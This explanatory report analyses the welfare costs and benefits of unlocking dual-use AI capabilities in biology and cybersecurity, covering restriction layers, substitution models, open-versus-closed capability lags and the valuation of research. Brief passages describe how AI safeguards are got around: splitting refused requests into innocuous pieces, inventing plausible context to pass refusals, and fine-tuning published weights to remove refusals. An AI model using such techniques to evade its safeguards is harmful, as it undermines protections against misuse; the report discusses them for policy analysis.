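# Estimating the welfare effects of unlocking dangerous but valuable AI capabilities

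## What it means to unlock a capability and how welfare is counted

AI developers restrict some of their models' capabilities, mostly in biology and cybersecurity, where the same skill can help make a vaccine or a weapon, or repair software or break into it. A restriction here means any measure that keeps some or all users from a capability a model has or could have. Unlocking a capability means relaxing that measure, for everyone or for chosen users. Unlocking does more good than harm if it raises welfare, which is the total of gains and losses to everyone affected, measured on one scale, usually money or lives. Economists have estimated such totals for dams, drugs and pollution rules for decades. Estimates for AI capabilities are newer and much less certain.

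Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" as an example of a request that nobody can judge from its wording. A vaccine researcher needs the answer to decide which part of a virus a vaccine should show to the immune system, but someone who wants a virus to evade existing immunity could ask the same question. If the model refuses, the researcher loses an hour, or perhaps an idea, whereas an answer gives the attacker one piece of the information needed for a long project. Wybitul points out that attackers can collect these pieces deliberately by splitting a request that any safety system would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking ones. The researcher and the attacker differ in who they are and what they intend, which the developer usually doesn't know.

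### Where a developer can restrict

A developer can restrict a capability at several points, from choosing the training text to deciding who may have a copy of the model. These restrictions differ in whom they stop and whether the developer can reverse them later.

| Layer | Whom it blocks | Can the developer undo a relaxation? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: leaving dangerous material out, or removing the knowledge afterwards | Everyone, including users the developer trusts | Yes on a hosted model, by going back to the earlier version |
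| Refusals: training the model to decline certain requests | People who ask plainly; people who invent a convincing context often get through | Yes on a hosted model, by replacing it |
| Classifiers: separate programs that screen requests and answers | Anyone whose exchange resembles a forbidden category, some harmless users among them | Yes, quickly, by resetting a threshold |
| Access tiers: reserving a capability for users with checked credentials | People without the credentials, including legitimate researchers who cannot get them | Yes, by closing accounts |
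| Withheld weights: keeping the trained parameters private | Everyone who would run, study or modify the model on their own machines | No; nobody can recall the copies |

Refusals and classifiers both depend on what the user types, and users can make up a laboratory, a job and a purpose. Classifiers also block some legitimate queries. Wybitul gives a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, a screening system from the AI company Anthropic. Access tiers, the basis of trusted access programmes, rely instead on an identity check or a biosafety certificate, but they shut out people in countries that issue no such certificate.

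The last layer affects the others. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing, and users can run it without the developer's classifiers. Knowledge left out of the training data is still missing from the published model, although a determined user can try to add it with further training. Removing knowledge after training, called unlearning, is even less reliable, because many methods hide the knowledge but leave it in the model, as Wybitul notes.

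Even a "yes" in the right-hand column applies only to future use, because a developer who tightens a classifier cannot take back what users have already learned.

### The accounting identity

The welfare effect of an unlocking comes down to one line:

change in welfare = added benefits − added harms − cost of losing the power to reverse the decision

Each term on the right is a marginal effect, the difference between what happens with the unlocking and what would have happened without it. If the attacker in the example could have found the answer in a textbook, the model's answer adds no harm, and if the vaccine researcher could have found it there too, it adds little benefit. The effects therefore depend largely on what substitutes (other routes to the same capability) exist and who has them.

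Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the same idea as a formula for comparing release policies. For a policy *r*,

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where *b*(t) is the flow of benefits at time *t*, *H*(t) is the flow of expected harm, ρ is the rate at which later effects count for less, and *I* is a one-time loss from irreversibility. The integral adds up benefits minus harms over all future time. Computing W with the capability unlocked, and subtracting W with the restriction in place, gives the identity above. Commey's benefit flow is broad. It takes in privacy, competition, local control and the ability to audit a model, and it can turn negative if a policy creates surveillance or dependency. In the baseline case *I* is zero for controlled access and positive for open weights, though Commey allows that a hosted service can suffer one-time losses too, for instance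 if someone compromises the provider.

The third term is the least familiar, so an invented example may help. Suppose an unlocking has a 90% chance of being benign and yielding $40 million a year, and a 10% chance of being a mistake that costs $200 million a year. Everyone will know which after one year. The expected value in the first year is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200, or $16 million. If the developer can reverse the decision, it will restore the restriction if the unlocking was a mistake, so the expected value is 0.9 × 40, or $36 million, in the second year and $52 million over both years. If the developer has published the weights, it can't restore the restriction, so the expected value is $16 million in each year and $32 million in total, which makes the cost of losing the ability to reverse the decision $20 million.

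If an analyst has already projected the bad case through both years, the harms include that $20 million, and subtracting it again would count it twice. Commey avoids this by using *I* only for losses that the flows leave out and keeping ordinary misuse in *H*.

### Putting gains and losses on one scale

The terms of the identity are expected values, meaning each outcome's value is multiplied by its probability and the results are added up, because nobody knows in advance whether a vaccine project will succeed or an attack will happen. If unlocking raises a vaccine project's chance of success from 20% to 30%, and success is worth $500 million, the added benefit is 10% of $500 million, or $50 million. If unlocking also raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion incident from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the added harm over one year is $10 million, and unlocking looks worthwhile. If the incident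 would instead cost $1 trillion, the added harm is $100 million, and unlocking no longer looks worthwhile. When the worst cases are rare and enormous, guesses about them can dominate the total.

Economists start an estimate like the $500 million with willingness to pay, the most a person or firm would give up to have something. Suppose a small biotechnology firm would pay up to $5,000 a year for a model's help with protein design. If the subscription costs $1,000, the firm gains the $4,000 difference, which is called consumer surplus. If serving the firm costs the developer $200, the developer earns $800, and their combined gain is $4,800. Raising the price to $3,000 would transfer $2,000 from the firm to the developer but leave the combined gain unchanged. If a rival model already gives the firm help worth $4,500, unlocking the capability adds only about $500 of value for the firm.

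The number of users or queries affected is a poor measure of welfare. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related request would add friction to only 0.85% of queries, and calls the effect on usefulness minimal. That may well be right, but answering a few virologists' questions could be worth more than polishing a great many emails.

Payments that move money from one party to another, such as the extra $2,000, are transfers. Leiserson explains that formal cost-benefit analysis treats them as cancelling out, and objects to what this hides, in *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 proposal for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy used by large partnerships and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the next administration moved to reverse one part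 of them, its analysis recorded only one economic effect, a $163 million reduction in compliance costs. Similarly, if an AI capability's gains went to drug companies and its risk to everyone else, the total would not show this, so an analyst who cares about it has to report it separately.

Analysts usually put a monetary value on deaths using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the cut would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. Analysts can use it to compare the benefit of a vaccine expected to save 20 lives ($200 million) with the harm of an attack that kills people, provided they use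 the same figure for lives saved and lives lost.

Much of the gain and most of the harm are what economists call spillovers, effects on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a vaccine also protects unvaccinated neighbours, and a pathogen can infect people who don't use AI. If a vaccine earns its maker $50 million and prevents $300 million in illness beyond what buyers paid for, an estimate based on the maker's revenue leaves out six-sevenths of the benefit.

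Discounting gives less weight to later gains and losses, partly because money invested today grows and partly because people prefer to have things sooner. A benefit of $100 million that arrives in 20 years is worth about $55 million today at a discount rate of 3% a year and about $26 million at 7%. A high rate can favour either restricting a capability or unlocking it. A new vaccine may take a decade to reach patients while misuse could begin within months, so a high rate would favour restriction. But copied weights stay in circulation indefinitely, and a high rate gives little weight to their distant harms, which favours unlocking.

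### What official guidance asks for

Governments have written these methods down. The US version is Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to agencies that write regulations. OMB replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but in *Executive Order 14192* (2025) President Trump told OMB to revoke the new text and reinstate the old one. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) confirms that the 2023 version is no longer in force. The circular in force in 2026 is therefore the one dated 17 September 2003. Circular A-94, its companion for federal spending, changed shortly afterwards through a memorandum titled "Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94", which the White House lists under 8 April 2025.

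Under the 2003 circular, agencies should estimate a probability distribution for uncertain effects where they can, and report expected values along with the range. The circular calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion. Agencies should generally assume that society is risk-neutral, so they should treat a certain loss of $10 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 billion as equally bad. When they cannot quantify an effect, the circular suggests a break-even calculation of how large it would have to be for benefits to equal costs. It also notes that waiting for information has value when a choice is hard to reverse. This guidance applies fairly directly to unlocking, except perhaps for risk neutrality, which is hardest to defend when the possible loss is a pandemic.

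The reversal matters most for discounting. The 2003 text uses rates of 3% and 7%. The 2023 draft proposed a default of 1.7%, and the final version used 2%. Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, had doubts about the 1.7% rate (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). At that rate, the $100 million benefit 20 years away would be worth about $71 million today, nearly three times its value at 7%.

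The UK government's current guidance, *The Green Book* (updated February 2026), covers the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach a government objective. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* gives standard factors by which analysts multiply each year's costs and benefits.

This guidance does not bind an AI company deciding whether to loosen a classifier. The argument for using it anyway is that it requires the company to set out all the effects of its decision. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, argue that benefit-cost analysis is the only form of regulatory analysis that considers all welfare effects, and that it protects against the "tunnel vision" of an agency that pursues one goal until it does more harm than good. They acknowledge that they are not neutral, since both worked in the White House office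 that reviews regulations when the 2003 circular came out. Still, an AI company could develop the same tunnel vision if its misuse team answers only for attacks or its sales team answers only for revenue.

Robinson, who has carried out such analyses for some 40 years, reports that in practice many studies of major US regulations lack reasonably complete estimates, and some put no number on benefits. She stresses the circular's warning that analysts "cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula". AI is harder to analyze than most of the subjects those agencies handle. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, states that even a perfect forecast of what models will be able to do would leave the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to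 quantify. It recommends monitoring and better evidence.

### Why a developer's ranking can differ from society's

The developer usually decides whether to unlock a capability, and it maximises its own objective. Commey writes a private laboratory's objective as profit minus χ times the discounted harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Unlike welfare, this objective leaves out most of the harm if χ is small, and all the benefits to other people unless the laboratory can charge for them.

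That can lead to too much unlocking. Suppose releasing a model's weights would earn a developer $30 million in profit, all of it taken from rivals, while users gain $20 million and victims of misuse lose $100 million. With χ at 0.1, the developer counts only $10 million of the victims' loss and expects to come out $20 million ahead. For society, the $30 million is a transfer, so the users' gain minus the victims' loss leaves a net loss of $80 million.

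The same objective can also lead a developer to provide too little access. A developer that sells scarce access to a powerful model may earn rents, which are profits above what it could make if the capability were widely available. Suppose that opening access would cost the developer $10 million in rents, give users $100 million in surplus and add $20 million of harm. If the developer counts its lost rents and only $2 million of the harm, it expects to lose $12 million and keeps the restriction. Opening access would have given society a net gain of $70 million (100 − 10 − 20).

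Making developers pay for harm corrects excessive release but not excessive restriction. With χ at 1, the first developer's payoff is 30 − 100 = −70, so it holds the weights back, as it should. The second developer's payoff falls to −10 − 20 = −30, which gives it even more reason to keep a valuable capability locked, because it would pay for all of the harm and still collect none of the $100 million. Publicity probably also discourages release, since an attack traced to a model makes news and a vaccine that nobody developed does not. Developers' choices are therefore weak evidence of whether restricting a capability is good for society or releasing it is safe.

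## Whose access a restriction delays

Developers' choices are weak evidence, so an analyst has to directly estimate the marginal effects of unlocking a capability, starting with who could get it anyway. A restriction delays people only until they find a substitute. Attackers and defenders look for substitutes in different places, so the same restriction might delay a criminal group by a month and a hospital's security team by two years.

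### The marginal-risk approach

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues, in Commey's summary, that analysts must measure the risk of an open model against its substitutes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers could complete a step of an attack with a search engine and textbooks, and 30 could do it with the model. The marginal risk comes from the extra 10 attackers, so a test that counted all 30 would make it look three times as large.

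In 2024, NTIA applied the same idea to both benefits and risks. It wanted the government to watch "leading indicators", such as what the best closed models could do, because open models would probably follow within months or years. The organisations that commented to NTIA disagreed about how long this delay was. The Center for AI Policy put it at about 1.5 years and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. Stability AI thought the delay was shrinking. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 and about eight to rival GPT-3.5.

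Assuming a single delay for everyone hides differences between groups. A state agency may be able to steal a model's weights or build its own version, while a volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software can do neither. The counterfactual therefore needs to list the groups affected, the substitutes available to each, and how long each substitute takes to obtain. It also needs to define an adequate substitute, which depends on the task. A rival model might be just as good at finding software flaws but unable to carry out a whole intrusion.

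### Three groups and their waiting times

Commey's welfare model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes while a restriction is in place. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives, and their number grows as access becomes cheaper and easier. Defenders are the many separate maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software and networks.

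Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait an exponentially distributed time for a substitute, so a group still waiting has the same chance of finding one next month however long it has looked. If λ is the yearly rate of finding a substitute, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). The rates for independent routes add up, so a rate of 0.3 for theft and 0.65 for a rival's release make 0.95 together. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

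If the developer releases the capability to everyone, each group's chance of having it rises to 1 immediately. The increase at time *t* is e^(−λt), the chance that the group would still have been waiting. Multiplying by *q*, the usefulness of the capability to that group, gives what release adds:

added capability at time *t* = q · e^(−λt)

With *q* set to 1 for both groups and the baseline rates, release raises the probability of having the capability after one year by 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. After three years, the increases are 0.06 and 0.12. The group that finds substitutes faster gains less from release because it would probably have had the capability anyway.

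Defenders sometimes find substitutes faster than attackers do. In one of Commey's examples, λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, and the capability is equally useful to both. After a year, release adds e^(−0.2), or 0.819, to the attackers and e^(−1.5), or 0.223, to the defenders. Release would give attackers about 3.7 times as much new capability as defenders, because most defenders would already have found a substitute.

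A large difference in usefulness can also outweigh a difference in speed. In another example, Commey gives attackers a λ of 2 and defenders a λ of 0.5, but makes the capability five times as useful to attackers. After one year, release adds 5e^(−2), or 0.677, to the attackers and e^(−0.5), or 0.607, to the defenders. But the two gains are equal after about 13 months, and after 18 months the defenders' gain is larger, at 0.472 compared with 0.249 for attackers. Because the choice of date can change the answer, it is better to report several dates.

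For opportunistic attackers, λ is close to zero, so release adds nearly the full *q* at any date. A restriction therefore has its largest effect on the least capable attackers, who would not get the capability without a release.

To estimate welfare, Commey multiplies each group's capability gain by the good or harm the group does with each unit, and adds any loss from irreversibility to the harms. Suppose a full unit of capability allows defenders to prevent $100 million of damage a year, sophisticated attackers to cause $80 million, and opportunistic attackers to cause $30 million. At the baseline rates, one year after release, defenders prevent an extra $50 million a year (0.50 × 100), while the attackers cause an extra $61 million (0.39 × 80 + 30). Release does net harm in this example, even though defenders gain more capability than the sophisticated attackers and achieve more with each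 unit. Other benefits of release, such as privacy or research, would have to exceed $11 million a year to change the result.

### When release beats control

Commey also compares broad release with controlled access over the whole future, using a simplified version of the model in which harm is proportional to capability. Control prevents less harm when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, so a higher λ for these attackers always strengthens the case for release. In some cases, release becomes better than control once λ passes a threshold.

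The threshold depends on two amounts. Let *D* be the advantage of control over release if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and let *H* be the total discounted harm they would do if they had the capability from the first day. With ρ as the discount rate, Commey's result comes to

λ* = ρ · θ / (1 − θ), where θ = D / H

If *D* is $60 million and *H* is $100 million, θ is 0.6. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the threshold is 0.525, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.9 years. Control is better than release if sophisticated attackers would need longer than that on average.

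No threshold exists if *D* is larger than *H*. Severe opportunistic misuse or large irreversible losses could raise *D* to $120 million, for instance. Even if sophisticated attackers found a substitute immediately, control would lose only $100 million of that advantage, so it would remain the better policy at every λ. There is also no threshold if the benefits of release are large enough to make *D* negative, because release is then better even if sophisticated attackers have no other route.

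The discount rate of 35% a year is far above the 3% and 7% in the US government's guidance. If θ stays at 0.6 and the rate falls to 3%, the threshold drops to 0.045 (an average wait of 22 years), and release beats control against almost any capable attacker. This is because a two-year delay is worth much less when later years count almost in full. A high rate might be reasonable if it also accounts for how quickly models go out of date, but Commey keeps it at 35% in every comparison.

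Some developers try to get defenders ahead of attackers by giving selected defenders access first. This creates a head start only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of that as

μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the selected defenders finish deployment, λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the window in years. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds with a probability of only 0.110. An unlimited window would raise that to just 1/9, or 0.111. At the baseline rates, where μ is 2.5, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. Faster patching would help the slow defenders far more than a longer window.

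The fullest version of Commey's model compares four policies and lets harm grow more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges, and recorded which policy gave the highest welfare for each combination. The last column of the table shows the results for wider ranges.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations won, reference ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
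|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights with safeguards that skilled users can remove | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes safeguarded weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights private and decides who may use the model | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights with few safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

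These percentages are shares of the input combinations that Commey assumed, not probabilities, so the 43.6% does not mean that publishing safeguarded weights has a 43.6% chance of being the right policy. Controlled access comes out best in only 7.7% of combinations with the narrower ranges, but in more than four times that share with the wide ones. The wide ranges include more extreme cases, such as very high opportunistic misuse or no benefit advantage from release. An analyst can therefore change a policy's rank by changing the ranges, without any new evidence.

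Within the reference ranges, the share of combinations in which controlled access wins depends more on opportunistic misuse and the benefits of release than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. The share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It falls from 31.5% in the lowest quarter for benefits to 6.5% in the highest, and from 25.3% in the quarter where substitution is slowest to 12.9% where it is fastest. Research on a limited budget should probably start by estimating how much opportunistic misuse would occur and what the benefits are worth.

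Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This is doubtful, because when a rival publishes a comparable open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* draws on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from non-specialist to expert level, the open model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that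 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations, and they contain no active defenders.

AISI also found that a network run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model. DeepSeek's model made less progress through the network with the same number of tokens. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Real costs may differ, because AISI used advertised prices and ran the open models through other providers. But a price gap of this size could matter more to an opportunistic attacker than a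 few months' delay.

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict how soon open models would match two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made a large jump in cyber ability in April. Newer measurements suggest that catching up took about half a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. This score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind those models. They add that some scores on the index rest on only a few tests.

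Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, concludes that models with similar capabilities had become available to attackers five months after the announcement, which in effect measures the defenders' head start. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 still scores below Mythos Preview (165) on Epoch's index. If five months is about right, Commey's baseline rates would give a selected defender a 55% chance of finishing in time.

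The most recent study, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), found a similar pattern on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", meaning that freely available models have improved about as fast as the best closed ones.

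The gap in general ability looks smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights were released, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. Figures from different sources are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference point. A general lag is also a poor guide to the lag in a particular field, and AISI cautions against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, which would include biology.

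### Why a lag is not an acquisition time

These lags measure the time between two products, while λ in Commey's formula depends on how long a particular group takes to obtain something good enough for its purpose, so the lags shouldn't be put straight into the formula. If five months were taken as the average wait of sophisticated attackers, their λ would be 2.4, and release would add only 0.09 to their capability after a year (with *q* at 1), compared with 0.39 at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95.

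Moonshot announced its earlier model Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. Commey notes that OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it. But many organisations that can download Kimi K3 cannot run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. AMD, which makes such chips, fitted the 1.56-terabyte model onto eight of its MI355X processors, in a set-up meant for trying the model out rather than for peak performance. Even eight of these chips are more than most small hospitals and volunteer software projects can afford. They could pay someone else to host the model, but they would then have to send out confidential data that would stay in-house if they ran it locally.

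Models with similar average scores can also differ in a crucial skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI's joint study with the US government's AI testing centre, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model in June. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run code of the attacker's choosing, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against step 28.5 for the leading US models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. For an attacker who needs a reliable way to take over a machine, Kimi K3 was not yet an adequate substitute, even if a closed model had reached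 the same overall score only recently.

Some groups don't have to wait for an open model. A sophisticated attacker may steal weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train a copy on a closed model's answers (distillation). Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached the published scores earlier with private models, in which case an insider or a thief could have had the capability before the date from which the lag is measured. However, the lag is measured only for closed models that an open one has already matched. On 3 December the best closed model scored 368 on the index Raschka used and the best open one 337, and nobody yet knows how long that gap will last.

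The lag also ends before anyone has done any good or harm. A defender who obtains a model still has to find a flaw, test a patch and get people to install it. A hosted model may also refuse to help with the attack code that defenders need to examine. Attackers have more to do too. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Firefox flaw that Epoch's researchers exploited with GLM-5.3. To use it, a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

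Most importantly, a lag gives one number for everyone, while the argument about restrictions depends on the difference between groups. Commey concludes that the published evidence does not settle λ for either attackers or defenders, and proposes that developers and reviewers record four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and its first effective use by each group. Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July 2026, hosted access began the same day, and its weights were published on 27 July. The dates of first effective use would have to come from the hospitals and software maintainers that try to use the model and, for attackers, from investigations of what they used.

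## Valuing innovations that have not been made yet

Once analysts know how long a restriction delays a vaccine laboratory, they must estimate what the laboratory would have achieved in that time. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) explains that this is harder than estimating risk. A laboratory accident causes a pandemic only if several events happen in turn, and analysts can estimate the chance of each from accident records and models of disease spread. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance each year of infecting a worker, the worker has a 1 in 10 chance of infecting someone outside, and that infection has a 1 in 5 chance of spreading widely. The yearly risk of a pandemic is then 1 in 25,000. All three numbers may be wrong, but people who disagree about the risk can argue about a specific number.

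Nobody can write a similar list for the benefits, because people do research partly to find out what is there. Critics said the scientists who reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus had promised vague future benefits. The scientists later argued that their work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone listing the benefits of venom research beforehand would probably have thought of antivenoms rather than a drug for high blood pressure.

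Farquhar and colleagues price only the risk and leave grant reviewers to judge the benefit, but a welfare estimate needs a number for both.

### The average return to research

An analyst can avoid listing discoveries by looking at what research yields across the whole economy. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine a country that stops innovating for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. The country saves a year of research spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. This gives

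benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

where *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, *r* is the discount rate, and *x/y* is the share of national income spent on research and development (R&D). For the United States, they use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and an R&D share of 2.7%, which gives (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027, or $13.3 of benefit per dollar. Because the calculation covers all R&D spending and all growth, it includes the cost of failed projects and cancels out sales that one firm merely takes from another.

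The result depends on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 of R&D |
|---|---|
| Baseline: benefits start at once, 5% discount rate | $13.3 |
| 7% discount rate | $9.5 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Growth also requires businesses' net investment in buildings and equipment | $5.3 |
| Growth also requires all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.0 |

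Other corrections would raise the figure. For instance, national income largely excludes the value of longer lives, and American research also benefits other countries.

Suppose unlocking a restricted model would make $100 million of yearly biology research 2% more productive. That is roughly equivalent to adding $2 million of research, which would be worth between $8 million and $27 million at the returns in the table. However, the 2% is a guess, and the average return covers everything from vaccines to video games. Extra research may also return less than the average if researchers pursue their best ideas first, which is why Jones and Summers treat marginal returns separately.

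Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, also published a high estimate, based on a calculation it calls highly stylized. It estimates that a dollar of R&D does about 45 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. But in the same calculation, a dollar given to someone earning $500 a year does more than twice as much good as the R&D dollar, so a high return measured in dollars does not make research the best use of money.

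### Prices, life-years and expert judgement

If analysts know roughly who would use a capability and for what, they can use more specific methods. Consumer surplus works best for services that people already use. For example, an analyst can vary the price of a protein-design model, or offer users money to give it up for a month, and see how they respond. Estimates of what users save by switching to open models use similar reasoning.

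A drug that nobody has discovered has no price and no customers, so the analyst can only measure what laboratories would pay for a better chance of finding it. This measure leaves out most of the benefit to patients and can include gains that come at a rival's expense. Suppose two firms are racing for a $100 million patent, and a model would raise one firm's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. That firm would pay up to $20 million for the model, but society would gain nothing if the drug would reach patients on the same day whoever won.

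For medical advances, analysts often count years of life rather than lives. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million and the people it was estimated from have 40 years left on average, a year of life is worth $250,000, ignoring discounting. A drug that gives 1,000 patients five more years each is then worth $1.25 billion, before subtracting the cost of making and delivering it. Counting the same patients as 1,000 lives saved would give $10 billion, so the choice of method matters a great deal for diseases of old age.

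This method needs the number of patients and the size of the effect. A clinical trial can measure the effect of an existing drug, but for a drug that does not exist yet, the analyst must use figures from earlier drugs for similar diseases and multiply them by the chance of success. The number of life-years lost to the disease at least sets an upper limit on what any treatment could save.

Experts can supply some of the missing probabilities. They are probably better at answering narrow questions, such as how many months a model would save in choosing a vaccine target, than at valuing the whole capability. Farquhar and colleagues note that even the most experienced researchers find it difficult to value a project in advance. Experts who want to use the model also have an interest in the answer. The result also depends on how the analyst combines the estimates. If nine experts value a capability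 at $10 million and a tenth values it at $1 billion, the median is $10 million and the mean is $109 million. An analyst who uses the median ignores the tenth expert, who may have spotted something important, but one who uses the mean lets that expert largely determine the result.

### Discoveries that come sooner

Unlocking a capability often brings forward a discovery that someone would have made anyway. The value is then roughly the yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years gained.

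Suppose a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year and unlocking the capability brings it to patients eighteen months sooner. Unlocking then saves 10,000 × 1.5 = 15,000 lives, worth $150 billion at $10 million each. If the treatment arrives in 10 years instead of 11.5, the present value is about $109 billion at a 3% discount rate and $72.5 billion at 7%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that nobody else would ever have found the treatment, and counted 20 years of use, would credit unlocking with 200,000 lives, about 13 times the correct number.

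The figure of 15,000 holds even if doctors adopt the treatment slowly, provided that every stage of adoption happens eighteen months earlier and the treatment eventually saves 10,000 lives a year. Slow adoption delays the gain, so discounting reduces its present value. Multiplying the annual lives saved by the years gained works badly when the need is temporary. A vaccine that arrives eighteen months sooner could save very few people if the epidemic is already over, or far more than a normal year's worth if it arrives just before the peak.

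Saving eighteen months of laboratory work also brings the treatment forward by less than eighteen months if the project then has to wait for a factory or a place in a clinical trial. If an adequate rival model comes out three months later, unlocking the capability probably brings the treatment forward by three months at most, which saves 2,500 lives. If the project has only a 10% chance of success, the expected number falls to 250.

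### A few successes carry most of the value

Most inventions earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the data set. *Returns on Research and Development for 1990s New Drug Introductions* (Grabowski, Vernon and DiMasi, 2002) found that the top tenth of new drugs accounted for about half of the total value. These are returns to the innovators, so the value to society could be more or less concentrated.

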